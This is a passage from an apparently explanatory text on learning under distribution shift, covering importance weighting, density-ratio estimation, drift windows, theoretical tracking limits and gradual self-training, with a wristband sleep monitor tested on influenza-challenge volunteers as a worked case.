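### What weighting costs

A few old examples may receive most of the weight, and the estimate then depends on those few. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

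n_eff = (Σ rᵢ)² / Σ rᵢ²

In a large sample, the effective sample size is close to n / E₀[r²], because the average weight is 1. Suppose the old and new inputs are both normally distributed with variance 1, and their means differ by δ. Then r(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2), where x is measured from the old mean, and E₀[r²] = exp(δ²). The effective sample size is therefore about n exp(−δ²).

| Difference in means | Old examples above the new mean, out of 1,000 | Effective size of 1,000 examples |
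|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 309 | 779 |
| 1 | 159 | 368 |
| 2 | 23 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 |

Half of the new inputs lie above the new mean, so the second column shows how little the old data cover them as the shift grows. The loss is serious for a personal model, where seven labelled nights would count as fewer than three after a shift of one standard deviation. The effective size computed from a sample is also unreliable when the shift is large, because it can never fall below 1 and is too high when the sample is missing the examples that would have had the largest weights.

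Small shifts in many inputs add up. For independent inputs, δ² is the sum of the squared shifts, so a shift of half a standard deviation in each of 16 inputs has the same effect as a shift of two standard deviations in one. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, therefore recommend selecting features or reducing the number of dimensions before weighting. But if the operator drops an input that affects the label, P(Y|X) may no longer be constant for the remaining inputs.

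The weights can also be too variable for the usual guarantees. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) proves guarantees for unbounded weights if their second moment, E₀[r²], is finite. Ordinary changes can break this condition. If both distributions are normal with the same mean, the second moment is infinite once the new variance is at least twice the old, a rise of about 41% in the standard deviation.

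One remedy is to weaken the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. In the example with a shift of two standard deviations, taking square roots raises the effective sample size from 18 to 368. It also introduces bias, because the weighted data then have a mean of 1, halfway between the old mean and the new. The best power depends on how badly the model is misspecified, which the operator doesn't know. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) avoids choosing a single power. It fits a linear model at each of several powers, from 0 (no weighting) to 1 (full weighting), and averages the models in proportions chosen from the data. The paper proves that in large samples with a misspecified model, this does as well as the best possible average of the same candidates.

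### Estimating the weights

The operator doesn't know either density and has to estimate the weights from old and new inputs. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* explains that estimating each density separately and then dividing tends to work poorly, because density estimation is itself hard. Division makes the errors worse. If the old density at some input is 0.001 but the estimate is 0.0005, the weight is twice what it should be.

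Direct methods estimate the ratio itself. A simple one trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, as the D3 drift detector does. If the classifier gives input x a probability q(x) of being new, the weight is

r(x) = (n₀/n₁) × q(x) / (1 − q(x))

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of old and new inputs. With 1,000 old inputs, 500 new ones and q(x) = 0.8, the weight is 2 × 4 = 8. If the operator uses cross-validation to choose between models, the held-out errors need the same weights.

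*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) estimates density ratios that have no upper limit. It first estimates a relative ratio, which compares the new density with a mixture of new and old and so cannot exceed a fixed limit. It then truncates this estimate and converts it back to an ordinary ratio. Its guarantees require the number of unlabelled inputs to grow as a power of the number of labelled examples. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that no efficient method can correct covariate shift without some restriction on the densities or on the function to be learned.

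### Weights for a continuous shift

These methods assume one old distribution and one new one, with plenty of inputs from each. On a stream, the input distribution may change at every step, and each step may supply only a few inputs. An estimate from the latest inputs alone is then too noisy, and one from the whole history is out of date.

In *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study a learner that starts with N₀ labelled examples and then receives only unlabelled inputs for T rounds. They assume that P(Y|X) never changes and that the importance weights never exceed a fixed limit. In each round, their method updates its estimate of the weights and retrains the model on the original labelled examples using those weights. They reduce the learning problem to estimating the weights well, by proving that the model's average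 excess risk, compared with the best model of the same form in each round, is at most proportional to the average error in the weights, plus a term of order 1/√N₀, ignoring logarithmic factors.

To do this, the method trains a logistic classifier to tell current inputs from original ones. If φ(x) is a vector of features of x and θ holds the classifier's parameters, the estimated weight is

r̂(x) = exp(−φ(x)ᵀθ)

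The method runs several copies of this classifier, each learning from a different stretch of the stream. It divides the rounds into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and starts a new copy at the beginning of each block. In round 100, for example, seven copies are active. One started in round 64, three in round 96 and three in round 100. Over 10,000 rounds, no more than 14 copies are ever active at once. A second algorithm averages the copies' parameters, giving more weight to those that have performed better so far. Copies with long histories should get the most weight while the distribution is stable, and recently started copies should get the most after it changes.

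The guarantee concerns dynamic regret, which compares the method's total loss with that of the correct weights for each round:

Regret = Σ L_t(r̂_t) − Σ L_t(r_t*)

L_t is the classification loss in round t, and r_t* is the true ratio. Ordinary regret uses a single fixed competitor, which would be too easy to beat on a drifting stream. Let V_T be the total movement of the input density, found by adding up the L₁ distances between consecutive rounds. With high probability, the dynamic regret is at most of order

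max(T^(1/3) V_T^(2/3), 1) + T/N₀

apart from logarithmic factors. The error in the weights is at most proportional to the square root of the regret per round, so the model's average excess risk is of order

1/√N₀ + max((V_T/T)^(1/3), 1/√T)

V_T/T is the average drift rate. Cutting it eightfold halves the drift term in the bound. If the drift never slows, this term never vanishes, however long the stream runs. More unlabelled inputs do not reduce the bound's first term either, because it depends on the number of original labels. Zhang and colleagues give evidence that no method could do much better on the drift term, even if it received the true label after each prediction. Their proof assumes that a logistic model on the chosen features can express the true ratio exactly.

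They tested their method, Accous, on streams that mixed two fixed datasets in changing proportions. The table shows the average error over 10,000 rounds when the stream repeatedly switched between the two, with five unlabelled inputs per round. The third column gives the error of the best of four methods that estimated the weights from the latest round alone.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Latest round only | Whole history | Accous |
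|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 37.85% | 37.00% | 39.17% | 36.45% |
| Breast | 9.92% | 6.52% | 4.67% | 3.68% |
| MNIST-SVHN (digits) | 11.28% | 10.21% | 13.68% | 9.54% |
| CIFAR10-CINIC10 (photographs) | 34.75% | 33.56% | 32.61% | 31.08% |

Using the whole history was worse than not adapting on two of the four datasets. In a similar test on synthetic data, Accous gave the most weight to the copies whose blocks were as long as the time between switches. Using the whole history can still be best when the shift is slow. When the mixture changed steadily on the Breast data, using the whole history gave an error of 3.59%, compared with 4.60% for Accous. The Diabetes results are weak evidence because the methods differ by less than the standard deviation between runs, which was more than 5 points.

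The researchers also trained a classifier on school yearbook portraits from before 1945 and adapted it to later portraits, ten at a time in chronological order. The whole-history method did well at first, but its errors became large after about 400 rounds. Accous had the lowest error. This test is closer to real use, but it may have involved more than covariate shift. If hairstyles changed differently for men and women, a feature such as hair length would no longer indicate the same label.

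The later WATCH monitor by Prinster and colleagues updates its importance weights with an online classifier like the one in Accous. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces the classifier with a method that calculates the density ratio in a single step. On three benchmarks with a moving target distribution, this method closely followed the true divergence between the current and original inputs, while methods based on numerical solvers were still unreliable after 50 steps. The experiment measured only the divergence, so it doesn't show how much the method would improve a predictive model.

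### Weighting examples by their age

Under concept drift, importance weights don't help, so the operator needs labels from the stream itself and should rely mainly on the recent ones. The simplest way is to train only on a window of the latest m labelled examples.

The best window balances two errors. The first is statistical error, which comes from having too few examples. With m examples, it is of order √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination. A linear classifier with nine inputs has d = 10.

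The second error comes from drift. Let Δ be the drift rate, here the most that any rule's error rate can change between one labelled example and the next. Across a window of m examples, the error rate can change by up to mΔ. With the constants set to one, the total is

error = √(d/m) + mΔ

This is the excess error, meaning how much more often the model is wrong than the best rule in the class. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

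m = (d / 4Δ²)^(1/3)

and the error at this window is about 1.9 (dΔ)^(1/3). For d = 10, a drift rate of 0.0001 gives a best window of about 630 examples and an error of 0.19. A rate of 0.001 gives about 136 examples and 0.41.

| Window m | Error when Δ = 0.0001 | Error when Δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 136 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 630 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 2,000 | 0.27 | Above 1 |

An error above 1 means the bound is uninformative. The table shows how error changes with the window and the drift rate, but it doesn't predict any particular model's accuracy, because the real constants are not 1.

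The drift rate is measured per labelled example, so scarce labels have the same effect as fast drift. If the rule moves by 0.0001 per reading and only every tenth reading gets a label, the rate becomes 0.001 and the best achievable error rises from 0.19 to 0.41. The formula also assumes independent examples, but minute-by-minute readings are not independent.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, proved a bound of this form. They measure drift by discrepancy, the most that a change in distribution alters the expected loss of any rule in the class. Earlier work had used the L₁ distance between distributions, which counts every change, whether or not it affects the loss. Mohri and Muñoz Medina give an example in which the L₁ distance is close to its maximum of 2 but the discrepancy is zero, because the inputs move only in a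 direction that doesn't affect the rules' predictions. For prediction intervals, *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) finds a similar trade-off, with a best window of order Δ^(−2/3) and an error of order Δ^(1/3), the same powers as above.

The operator can let the weights of old examples fade instead of dropping the examples at a fixed age. *Nonstationary Distribution Estimation via Wasserstein Probability Flows* (2025) describes exponential decay as a particularly appealing choice. An example k steps old gets a weight of λᵏ, which gives an effective sample size of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.99, the effective sample size is 199 and the average age of the data is 99 steps. A plain window of 199 examples has the same effective size and average age, so fading the weights doesn't remove the trade-off between having more data and having newer data. It does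 avoid a sudden change in the model when an influential example leaves the window.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift rate

Operators rarely know the drift rate. Most drift detectors leave the window size for the user to set, according to *The Window Dilemma* (2026). ADWIN sets its window automatically to track a single average, such as a model's error rate. Choosing training data is harder because the window has to suit every rule the learner might pick.

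Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, solved the case in which the input distribution is fixed and some rule in the class is perfect at each moment. Their method extends the window into the past as long as some rule makes at most about d mistakes on it, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. In the best window, today's correct rule disagrees with only about d of the past labels, so the method's window is at least that long. The rule it selects is nearly as accurate as if the operator had known the drift rate. The method depends heavily on clean labels. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, every rule keeps making mistakes, so the window stops growing even when nothing has changed.

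Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, removed the need for a perfect rule. Their procedure starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window:

1. Take the latest r examples and the latest 2r.
2. Find the rule whose error rate differs most between the two sets.
3. If the difference is at most four times the statistical error expected from r examples, double r and repeat.
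4. Otherwise, stop and train on the latest r examples.

The procedure never estimates the drift rate. If the two sets agree, doubling the window reduces the statistical error and adds little drift error. If they disagree by more than chance would explain, substantial drift must have occurred within the latest 2r examples, and any longer window would also include it. Mazzetto and Upfal proved that the procedure's error is within a constant factor of the best that any window could guarantee, apart from a very small extra term. They also proved a matching lower bound for learners of any kind.

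A learner that adapts to the data can do much better than one that plans for the worst case. In one example, the correct labels in two small regions keep switching back and forth, so the rule changes by Δ at every step but is never further than Δ from its present form. A learner that knows only the drift rate picks a short window of recent data and has an error bound of order Δ^(1/3), or 0.1 for Δ = 0.001. The adaptive procedure can use a long history, and its error approaches order Δ, or 0.001.

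The constants limit the procedure's use on small datasets. The error rates of the two sets can differ by at most one half, because the smaller set makes up half of the larger one. With d = 10 and a statistical error of √(d/r), the stopping threshold stays at or above one half until r exceeds 640. Given enough data, the shortest window the procedure could return is therefore 1,024 examples, even if the rule reversed completely 200 examples ago. Step 2 can also be slow, because it requires training a classifier with the labels of the newer half flipped, which is computationally hard to do exactly for many types of model.

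*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of optimisations needed for training to one, from a number that grows with the logarithm of the history's length, but the error bound is larger by a logarithmic factor. The method estimates each rule's current loss by treating its past losses as a noisy signal. A Haar wavelet transform rewrites this signal as an overall average plus the differences between neighbouring stretches, at every length from single examples upwards. The method shrinks all these differences towards zero, removes the ones small enough to be noise, and reconstructs the latest value. The estimate is the average of the whole history if only noise is present, but stays closer to the recent level if recent losses are clearly higher.

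In their simulations, the wavelet method's advantage over Mazzetto and Upfal's adaptive window depended on the shape of the signal. On a smooth signal with oscillations of varying speed and a low, known noise level, the mean squared error was 0.511 for the adaptive window, 0.068 for Haar wavelets and 0.007 for a smoother type of wavelet. On a signal that jumped at random between 0 and 1, with an unknown noise level, the adaptive window did slightly better, with an error of about 0.21 compared with 0.24 to 0.29 for Haar wavelets.

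Baby and colleagues also used the method to choose between models of Dubai apartment prices over 192 months. Each month, they trained two types of model on five window lengths and, from these ten models, picked the one with the lowest estimated current error. The wavelet method helped most when there was little labelled data for comparing the models. With 1% of the data available for this choice, Haar wavelets gave a mean squared error of 0.0722, compared with 0.0790 for an earlier adaptive-window method. With 5%, the earlier method was slightly better, at 0.0719 against 0.0736.

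*Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for neural networks that runs several copies of any online learner, each with a different length of history, and chooses between them at each step. As with Accous, the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The method consistently improved the accuracy of the original learners on text and image data.

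### How fast a learner can follow a moving rule

Even the best window leaves some error. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, asked how fast the correct rule can change while a learner keeps its error rate at or below ε. In their model, inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. The correct rule always belongs to a known class of VC dimension d, and consecutive rules disagree on at most a fraction Δ of inputs. The learner receives the true label after each prediction.

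They analysed a learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on a window of recent examples. A rough argument gives the speed it can tolerate. When a perfect rule exists, the learner needs about d/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε. While it collects them, the rule moves by up to dΔ/ε. This movement must also be no more than about ε, so

Δ ≤ ε²/d, approximately

Helmbold and Long proved this up to a constant and a factor of ln(1/ε), and Long later removed the logarithmic factor. However, finding the rule with the fewest mistakes can be very slow. Helmbold and Long's faster method applies to more types of rule, but the drift rate it tolerates is smaller by a further factor of d. For linear classifiers with uniformly distributed inputs, Hanneke and colleagues later found a fast method that comes close to the better rate.

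Helmbold and Long also proved that, for linear classifiers and box-shaped rules, no learner can tolerate a drift rate above a constant times ε²/d. They illustrate this with a water truck that drives slowly along a dusty road and is either spraying or empty. At each step, the learner predicts whether a random point on the road is wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry. The first time the random point is behind the truck, the learner can only guess, and after that it knows whether the truck is spraying.

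Now suppose there are d roads of equal length, each with its own truck, and together the trucks pass a share Δ of the total length at each step. After √(d/Δ) steps, they have passed a share √(dΔ). For any given road, the chance that the learner has not yet seen a point behind the truck is then about 60%. The next point falls behind a truck with probability √(dΔ), and an uninformed guess is wrong half the time, so the learner is wrong with probability about 0.3 √(dΔ). With ten roads and a drift rate of 0.0001, this is about 1% at step 316. More computing power would not help, because the learner has no evidence about the trucks on roads where it has not seen such a point.

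The limit is stricter when no rule in the class is perfect, which theorists call the agnostic case. With a perfect rule available, a rule with an error rate of ε gives itself away by making a mistake in about 1/ε examples. When even the best rule makes mistakes, the learner has to tell an error rate of, say, 10% from one of 10% plus ε, which takes about 1/ε² examples. It therefore needs a window of about d/ε², during which the rule moves by dΔ/ε². For this movement to be at most ε, the drift rate must satisfy

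Δ ≤ ε³/d, approximately

This is the earlier window formula, error ≈ (dΔ)^(1/3), solved for the drift rate. Mohri and Muñoz Medina credit Long with showing that a learner can achieve this error, and Barve and Long with proving that no learner can do better in general. In both cases ε is the error due to learning and drift, and in the agnostic case it is added to the best rule's own error.

| Target for ε, with d = 10 | Tolerable drift rate with a perfect rule | Tolerable drift rate in the agnostic case |
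|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.0008 |
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.00025 | 0.0000125 |

These figures are again calculated with the constants set to one. The rates are per labelled example, so an operator who wants to halve the excess error in the agnostic case needs about eight times as many labels per day. Helmbold and Long suggest using such results to decide how often to inspect products on an assembly line as the machines slip out of alignment.

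These limits apply to the worst-case drift of a given speed. A learner may do better when the drift follows a pattern, and Mazzetto and Upfal cite work on more precise guarantees for drift in a constant direction. After an abrupt change, which exceeds all of these rates, the learner has to collect a new window of labelled examples. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the window is about 100 examples if a perfect rule exists and 1,000 in the agnostic case.

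### Where the speed limits apply

The limit in Helmbold and Long's theorem applies when the correct rule changes, the input distribution stays fixed, and the learner receives a true label after every prediction. It therefore doesn't show how fast a model can adapt to covariate shift without labels, though some papers cite it for this. Under pure covariate shift, the rule stays the same, so Δ in the theorem is zero however fast the inputs change.

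Later results for labelled data allow the input distribution to change. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) gives an algorithm for slow changes in both the input distribution and the rule, with an error within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The closest result here for unlabelled streams is by Zhang and colleagues, who measure how the input distribution changes and assume that the rule is fixed. Bounds for learning from pseudo-labels rely on different assumptions.

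| Result | Input distribution | Correct rule | Labels on the stream | Error due to drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmbold and Long, refined by Long | Fixed | Moves, always in the class | After every prediction | (dΔ)^(1/2) |
| Agnostic limit | May move | May move, need not be in the class | After every prediction | (dΔ)^(1/3) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Moves | Fixed | None | (V_T/T)^(1/3) |

Part of Helmbold and Long's theorem also applies to learners without labels. If the rule changes too fast for a learner to track with every label, it can't be tracked without labels either. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner without labels can track slower drift. At a drift rate of 0.0001, the correct rule could differ from the original on half of all inputs after 5,000 readings, without any change in the inputs themselves.

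## Updating a model on its own predictions

Many streams have no true labels after deployment, so the operator cannot retrain on recent labelled data when the relation between inputs and labels changes. In self-training, the model predicts labels for a batch of new inputs, and the operator fits a new model to those inputs as if these pseudo-labels were true. This works only if most of the pseudo-labels are right.

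### Why small steps help

Suppose a wearer's heart rate is always between 50 and 60 beats per minute during sleep and between 70 and 80 while awake. The model sets its threshold at 65, halfway between the highest reading labelled sleep and the lowest labelled waking. An illness then raises every reading by 20. If the rise is sudden, every reading is at least 70, so the model labels the whole night as waking and has no examples of sleep to learn from. If the rise comes in five steps of 4 and the operator retrains the model on its own labels after each one, the model labels every reading correctly.

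| Rise so far | Sleeping readings | Waking readings | Threshold used for pseudo-labels | Threshold after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54–64 | 74–84 | 65 | 69 |
| 8 | 58–68 | 78–88 | 69 | 73 |
| 12 | 62–72 | 82–92 | 73 | 77 |
| 16 | 66–76 | 86–96 | 77 | 81 |
| 20 | 70–80 | 90–100 | 81 | 85 |

Each step must be smaller than 5 beats, the distance from the threshold to the nearest reading. After a single jump of 12, sleeping readings would lie between 62 and 72, and the model would label those above 65 as waking. The new threshold would be halfway between the closest readings on either side of 65, so it would hardly move. If sleeping readings are evenly spread, the model would miss 70% of them, and further rounds of self-training would not help.

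### How errors build up

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. Their method, gradual self-training, trains a model on labelled data and then retrains it on each later batch in turn, using only that batch and its pseudo-labels.

The theorem's main condition limits the distance between successive batches, measured separately for each class. It uses the Wasserstein-infinity distance, which is the smallest distance d such that one distribution can become the other without any point moving further than d. This distance, ρ, must be less than 1/R, the target margin between the classifier's boundary and the data. In the heart-rate example, ρ is 4 and the margin is 5. The theorem also assumes that the share of each class never changes and that each batch has a linear classifier that fits it well. The best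 classifier may differ from batch to batch, so the result covers some kinds of concept drift.

For one step, the bound is

L_new ≤ (2 / (1 − ρR)) L_old + α* + sampling error

L_old is the old model's loss on the old batch, L_new is the retrained model's loss on the new batch, and α* is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could achieve on the new batch. The loss is 0 for a point on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin, rises to 1 as the point approaches the boundary, and stays at 1 on the wrong side. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled inputs in the batch.

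With ρ = 4 and a margin of 5, the multiplier is 10. In the example the classes never overlap, so the loss starts at zero and stays there. If both the initial loss and α* were 1%, the bound would be 11% after one step and over 100% after two, even without sampling error. Even for very small shifts the multiplier is 2, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the loss itself doubles about every two steps until it reaches 50%.

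Under stronger assumptions, errors need not build up. If each class has a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, the class means move slowly compared with the distance between them, and unlabelled data are unlimited, a model that starts close to the best classifier can recover the best classifier at every step. The proof also assumes that each update finds the best solution near the previous one, which ordinary self-training may not do.

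Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that grows linearly. After T steps, the error is at most

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here ε₀ is the original model's error on its own data, and Δ is the average Wasserstein distance between successive batches. O omits constants, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors. This distance can average over how far points move, so a few outliers affect it less than they affect the Wasserstein-infinity distance. The proof assumes that the classifier's output changes only gradually as its input changes. A small movement of the data can then change the error only slightly, and retraining on pseudo-labels keeps the new model close to the old one, so each step adds to the error instead of multiplying it.

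The linear bound does not show that self-training is better than leaving the model unchanged. Wang and colleagues also prove that any fixed classifier's error rises by at most a constant times the distance between the first and last distributions, which is at most TΔ. A frozen copy of the original model therefore has a similar guarantee, without the sampling terms. The exponential bound is looser, but it covers cases in which the frozen model gets every label wrong while gradual self-training with unlimited unlabelled data gets every label right.

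TΔ is the length of the path from the first distribution to the last. Dividing a fixed path into more steps makes each step smaller, but every retraining adds some sampling error. In experiments on four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that error on the final data first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased. The best number of steps depends on constants and logarithmic factors that the bound doesn't give, so an operator would have to find it by experiment.

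### Rotated digits and mixed digits

Kumar and colleagues tested gradual self-training on images of handwritten digits. The labelled images were rotated by 0 to 5 degrees. The unlabelled images covered the angles from 5 to 60 degrees, with those at 55 to 60 degrees as the final set. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the model could not learn from the same image at successive angles. They also tested the method on the yearbook portraits. The first 2,000 portraits were labelled, the next 14,000 were unlabelled, and the following 2,000 were used for the final test.

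| Method | Accuracy on final digits | Accuracy on final portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final images only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images together | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Pooling the unlabelled images, instead of training on them in order of angle, kept the same intermediate angles but lost most of the benefit on the digits. The order matters because the model can label images accurately at 10 degrees before it can do so at 50 degrees.

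The researchers then kept the first and last sets of digits but changed the batches between them. They mixed a growing share of the final images into each batch, from 5% in the first to 100% in the twentieth, instead of turning the images a little further each time. Gradual self-training now reached only 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for self-training on the final images alone. The difference is well within the variation between runs.

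Each batch differed from the one before in only 5% of its images, which is a small change by a measure such as total variation distance. But each replacement rotated an image by about 55 degrees, which is a large change in Wasserstein distance. The model had no images at 20 or 40 degrees, so it couldn't learn how a digit changes as it rotates. From the first batch, most of its pseudo-labels for the new images were wrong, and it learned those mistakes when it was retrained.

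Gradual self-training needs what the first section calls incremental change, in which the data pass through intermediate states. In gradual change, old and new states alternate without these intermediate states. For example, a wearer who moves to night work one shift at a time gives the model more and more night shifts, but none halfway between a day shift and a night shift. A drift rate based only on how many examples change would not distinguish incremental from gradual change.

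Sagawa and Hino (2022), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows*, address the case where intermediate datasets are few and the gaps between them are large. A wearable device has this problem when its owner doesn't wear it for a month. Sagawa and Hino argue that self-training fails in this case, and instead use a reversible neural network to learn a continuous path between the available distributions.

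### Hard labels and regularisation

A model that retrains on its own predictions may not change at all. If the pseudo-labels are probabilities, such as "70% asleep", the old model already fits them perfectly. The old model also gets every hard label right, such as "asleep", but a linear classifier can then reduce its loss by scaling up all its weights, which makes it more confident without changing the labels it predicts.

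Regularisation prevents this by limiting the size of the weights, so the model has to move its boundary away from the data to reduce its loss. In the heart-rate example, placing the threshold halfway between the two groups has the same effect. In a separate comparison on the rotated digits, Kumar and colleagues found that gradual self-training reached 83.8% accuracy with hard labels and regularisation, 45.8% without regularisation, and 44.1% with probabilities as labels.

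Adding more data did not remove the need for regularisation. On a fixed set of 2,000 digits rotated in steps of 3 degrees, accuracy was 93.1% with regularisation and 55.7% without. With 20,000 digits, the figures were 87.4% and 55.1%. In ordinary supervised learning, regularisation matters less as the dataset grows, but here it also causes the model to change when it trains on its own predictions.

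### A sleep monitor that labels its own data

An early application to personal data was the sleep monitor that She and colleagues described in 2019. *Adaptive multi-channel event segmentation and feature extraction for monitoring health outcomes* (She, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) presented a revised version with a simulation. The monitor used a wristband that recorded movement, heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance. It had no true sleep labels at any stage.

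The monitor first divided the recording into 10-minute periods and computed the mean, median and standard deviation of each signal. To choose among these 12 features, the researchers assumed that people are usually awake around 9 p.m. and asleep around 4 a.m., and kept the features that separated the two times well. For the full recordings, these were the median and standard deviation of heart rate and the standard deviation of movement.

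The first pseudo-labels came from a hidden Markov model fitted to 36 hours of healthy baseline data. The model assumes that the wearer is always in one of two hidden states. Each state has its own normal distribution of readings, and the wearer moves between states with fixed probabilities. Fitting finds the distributions and probabilities that best explain the readings, and the fitted model then assigns each 10-minute period to a state. The baseline contained 216 such periods but only one full night.

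From then on, the monitor worked in three-hour batches:

1. It took a window of recent data with the labels it had already assigned.
2. It used Fisher's linear discriminant to combine the features into one score that best separated the two labels.
3. It labelled the 18 periods in the next three hours from their scores.
4. It repeated these steps for window lengths from 12 to 60 hours and kept the labels from the window with the highest separability index.
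5. It moved forward three hours and started again, treating the new labels as training data.

Fisher's discriminant multiplies the features x by a vector of weights:

z = wᵀx, where w = S_W⁻¹ (x̄_sleep − x̄_wake)

Here x̄_sleep and x̄_wake are the average feature values for the periods labelled sleep and waking, and S_W measures how much the features vary within each label. A feature gets a large weight if its two averages are far apart and it varies little within each label. The monitor then assigned each new period to the label whose average score was closer, allowing for the spread of the scores.

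She and colleagues chose three-hour batches because the fastest immune responses take a few hours, so the data should change little between batches. They intended the minimum window of 12 hours to include enough of both sleep and waking. They cited the theory by Kumar and colleagues in support of small steps, but that theory assumes that the share of each class stays the same, which doesn't hold here. A three-hour batch may be all sleep at 3 a.m. and all waking at noon.

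### Results in simulation

The 2020 paper simulated two signals that resembled heart rate and movement, so that the true states were known. In the stable case, the signals' distributions did not change. In one unstable case, average heart rate rose and then fell in both sleep and waking, by up to 10 and 15 beats per minute. In the other, it rose by up to 15 in sleep and fell by up to 15 in waking.

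In the main comparison, each method was trained on one simulated recording and tested on another. The two comparison methods were an ordinary hidden Markov model and one applied after detrending, which removes slow changes from each signal.

| Case | Hidden Markov model | Detrended hidden Markov model | Sleep monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Heart rate rises in both states | 0.896 | 0.913 | 0.936 |
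| Heart rate rises in sleep and falls in waking | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.976 |

The monitor was about four percentage points more accurate than the ordinary hidden Markov model in both unstable cases. In the last case, its average error in sleep session length was 0.4 hours, compared with 2.0 hours for the ordinary model.

However, these figures don't measure how well the monitor tracks a changing signal. The paper's appendix explains that testing on a separate recording switches off the adaptation, and that nobody would use the monitor this way. Results on the recordings each method adapted to are closer to real use. On those recordings, the monitor scored 0.992 when sleeping and waking heart rate moved in opposite directions, compared with 0.948 for the detrended model. When both rose, the detrended model scored slightly higher, at 0.956 compared with 0.949. Detrending normally uses readings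 from both before and after each moment, so it suits a finished recording better than a live one.

The simulation also spread its changes over several days. Average heart rate peaked in the fifth to seventh day-and-night session and changed by at most about 10 beats per minute from one session to the next. The simulation therefore did not test a full rise of 15 beats per minute at once, the kind of sudden change that She and colleagues warned about.

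### The viral challenge study

She and her colleagues then used the monitor on volunteers whom doctors had deliberately exposed to influenza 36 hours into a wristband recording. Daily nasal samples showed who became infected. Of the 39 people enrolled, 25 had usable data, and the researchers excluded five of these because too many of their readings were abnormal.

The 2019 version gives the virus as H3N2. The 2020 version gives it as H1N1 in the abstract and H1N2 in one passage. Its appendix lists a specific H1N1 strain, similar to one isolated in California in 2009, so H1N1 is the most likely.

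The researchers derived 196 features from the labelled sleep and waking sessions and tested how well each predicted infection. In the 2020 version, which used only the first 60 hours of data, the best feature was the variation of heart rate during sleep, with an AUC of 0.758. The 2019 version combined three features and reported an AUC of 0.844. These results are weak evidence that the features themselves predict infection. With nine infected and 11 uninfected people, the AUC of a feature unrelated to infection has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the best of 196 could reach 0.758 by chance.

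They are even weaker evidence that the labels were right, because a feature can predict infection even if the monitor confuses sleep with quiet waking. In the monitor's data, uninfected people also slept about two hours longer than infected ones. The 2019 version reports this difference for the first 24 hours after exposure, while the 2020 version gives the same figure for the whole 11 days. The difference may be real, since other studies have found that colds reduce sleep, or infection may have raised the sleeping heart rate and caused the monitor to miss some sleep. Neither version had sleep-laboratory recordings or diaries to distinguish these explanations.

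### Why high separability does not prove correct labels

Without true labels, the monitor could not choose the window that gave the highest accuracy, so it used the separability index instead. The index is the share of 10-minute periods, across the training window and the new batch, whose closest neighbour by score has the same label. It is near 1 when two groups form tight, distinct clusters and about 0.5 when their distributions are identical.

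Those values are for labels that are independent of the scores, but the monitor derives its labels from the scores. Suppose a 12-hour window and a three-hour batch together contain 90 periods, all from a person lying awake, and a threshold divides them into "asleep" and "awake". Only the two periods next to the threshold, one on each side, can have a closest neighbour by score with the other label, so the index is at least 88/90, or about 98%, even though every "asleep" label is wrong.

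The labels in the monitor's window came from earlier batches with slightly different thresholds, so its index can fall when the current classifier disagrees with past ones. But the index measures consistency over time, so it can stay high even when the model has been making the same mistake for two days.

The index also doesn't depend on what the groups represent, so swapping the "asleep" and "awake" labels leaves it unchanged. The 2019 version notes that waking heart rate may itself have two states, resting and active. A classifier that separated exercise from everything else could therefore get a high index while labelling every quiet evening as sleep. She and colleagues demonstrated the index on simulated groups whose true labels they knew. This shows that it measures overlap between known groups, but doesn't test it as a measure of accuracy.

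### Inferring where a user wants to move the cursor

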